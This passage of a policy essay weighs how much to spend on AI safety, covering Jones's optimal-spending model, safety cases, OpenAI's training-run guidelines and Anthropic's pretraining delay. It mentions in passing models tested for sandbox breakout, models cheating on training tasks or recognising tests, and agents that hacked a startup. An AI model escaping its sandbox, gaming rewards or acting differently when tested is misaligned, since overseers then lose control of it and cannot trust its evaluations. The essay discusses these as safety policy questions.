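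| Change to the assumptions | Best spending, share of national income |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's income removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

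Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of income and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1 percent and the other assumptions stay the same, recommended spending is zero.

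Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its income in the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a death risk of about 0.3 percent, though he concedes that nobody knows whether that was the right amount. Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent of American income at more than $310 billion a year, nearly a thousand times the $330 million a year that McAleese's 1,100 workers might cost. Adding the developers' compute would narrow the gap but still leave it very large.

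*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similarly large figure by a different method. Even with a risk of about 1 percent, the planner in its model would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid catastrophe. However, this is the willingness to pay for certain safety, which no available spending can guarantee. Jones's model allows for spending that does little to reduce risk, which is why a third of its estimates are zero.

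The effectiveness of spending is the weakest input, since nobody has spent anything close to these sums. A field of about a thousand people could not sensibly spend hundreds of billions of dollars next year. Jones's figures are more useful as evidence that society spends too little than as a guide to the right budget, and he says he can't give an exact number.

His results also imply that a constant ratio of effort to hazard would be the wrong target, even if the hazard were known perfectly. For each percentage point of risk, the best spending is zero when the risk is 0.1 percent, 16.6 percent of income when it is 0.5 percent, 15.8 percent when it is 1 percent and 11.6 percent when it is 2 percent. Two dangers of the same size can also deserve different budgets if money reduces one of them more easily.

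The calculation covers a whole society, while a developer weighs its own costs and gains. A company that spends more on safety pays the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, because most of the people it protects aren't its customers or shareholders. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Asking whether the risk is acceptable

A developer meets a sufficiency standard if the remaining risk is acceptable and fails if it isn't, regardless of how much it spent on safety. The standard therefore avoids ratios, and safety's share of the budget could fall every year without breaching it.

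Safety cases are the most developed version of this approach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Suppose a developer claims that a model in training will not reach the internet. It might support this by arguing that the sandbox blocks outside connections, monitors would notice an attempt, and staff would stop the run in time. Each of these claims needs evidence. To test the first, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. A reviewer can reject the case if any claim is weak, without knowing what the sandbox cost.

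In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases for reinforcement-learning runs, but these are so far a goal. New behavior emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of OpenAI's guidelines, which say developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat on training tasks, keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and limit how often a model may recognize a test before training has to stop. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal use or public release.

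OpenAI and Anthropic have also made recent delays depend on safety conditions rather than on a percentage. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said paused workloads would wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January 2027 and will delay it again if its safety and security improvements fall short.

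Deciding whether safety effort is sufficient still requires a judgment about hazard, so it has some of the same problems as the ratio. There are no agreed numerical thresholds for "acceptable" or "sufficiently minimize", and a company that writes its own safety case may look mainly for evidence that supports it. That happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

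Judging each model separately can also let the total risk grow. Suppose regulators accept a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per release. If ten developers each release ten models a year, every release can meet the standard while the chance of at least one catastrophe that year reaches about 9.5 percent. A limit on total risk would have to be divided among companies, and would get tighter for each of them as releases became more frequent.

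Amodei's proposals for legislation would take the final judgment away from developers. According to Mynavi News, he wants authorities to be able to block models whose protections lag behind their capability, and he wants government bodies or approved outsiders to test and audit frontier models. He also proposes a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A fixed wait is easy to enforce because it needs no estimate of hazard, but a developer could comply without learning anything about the model in that time.
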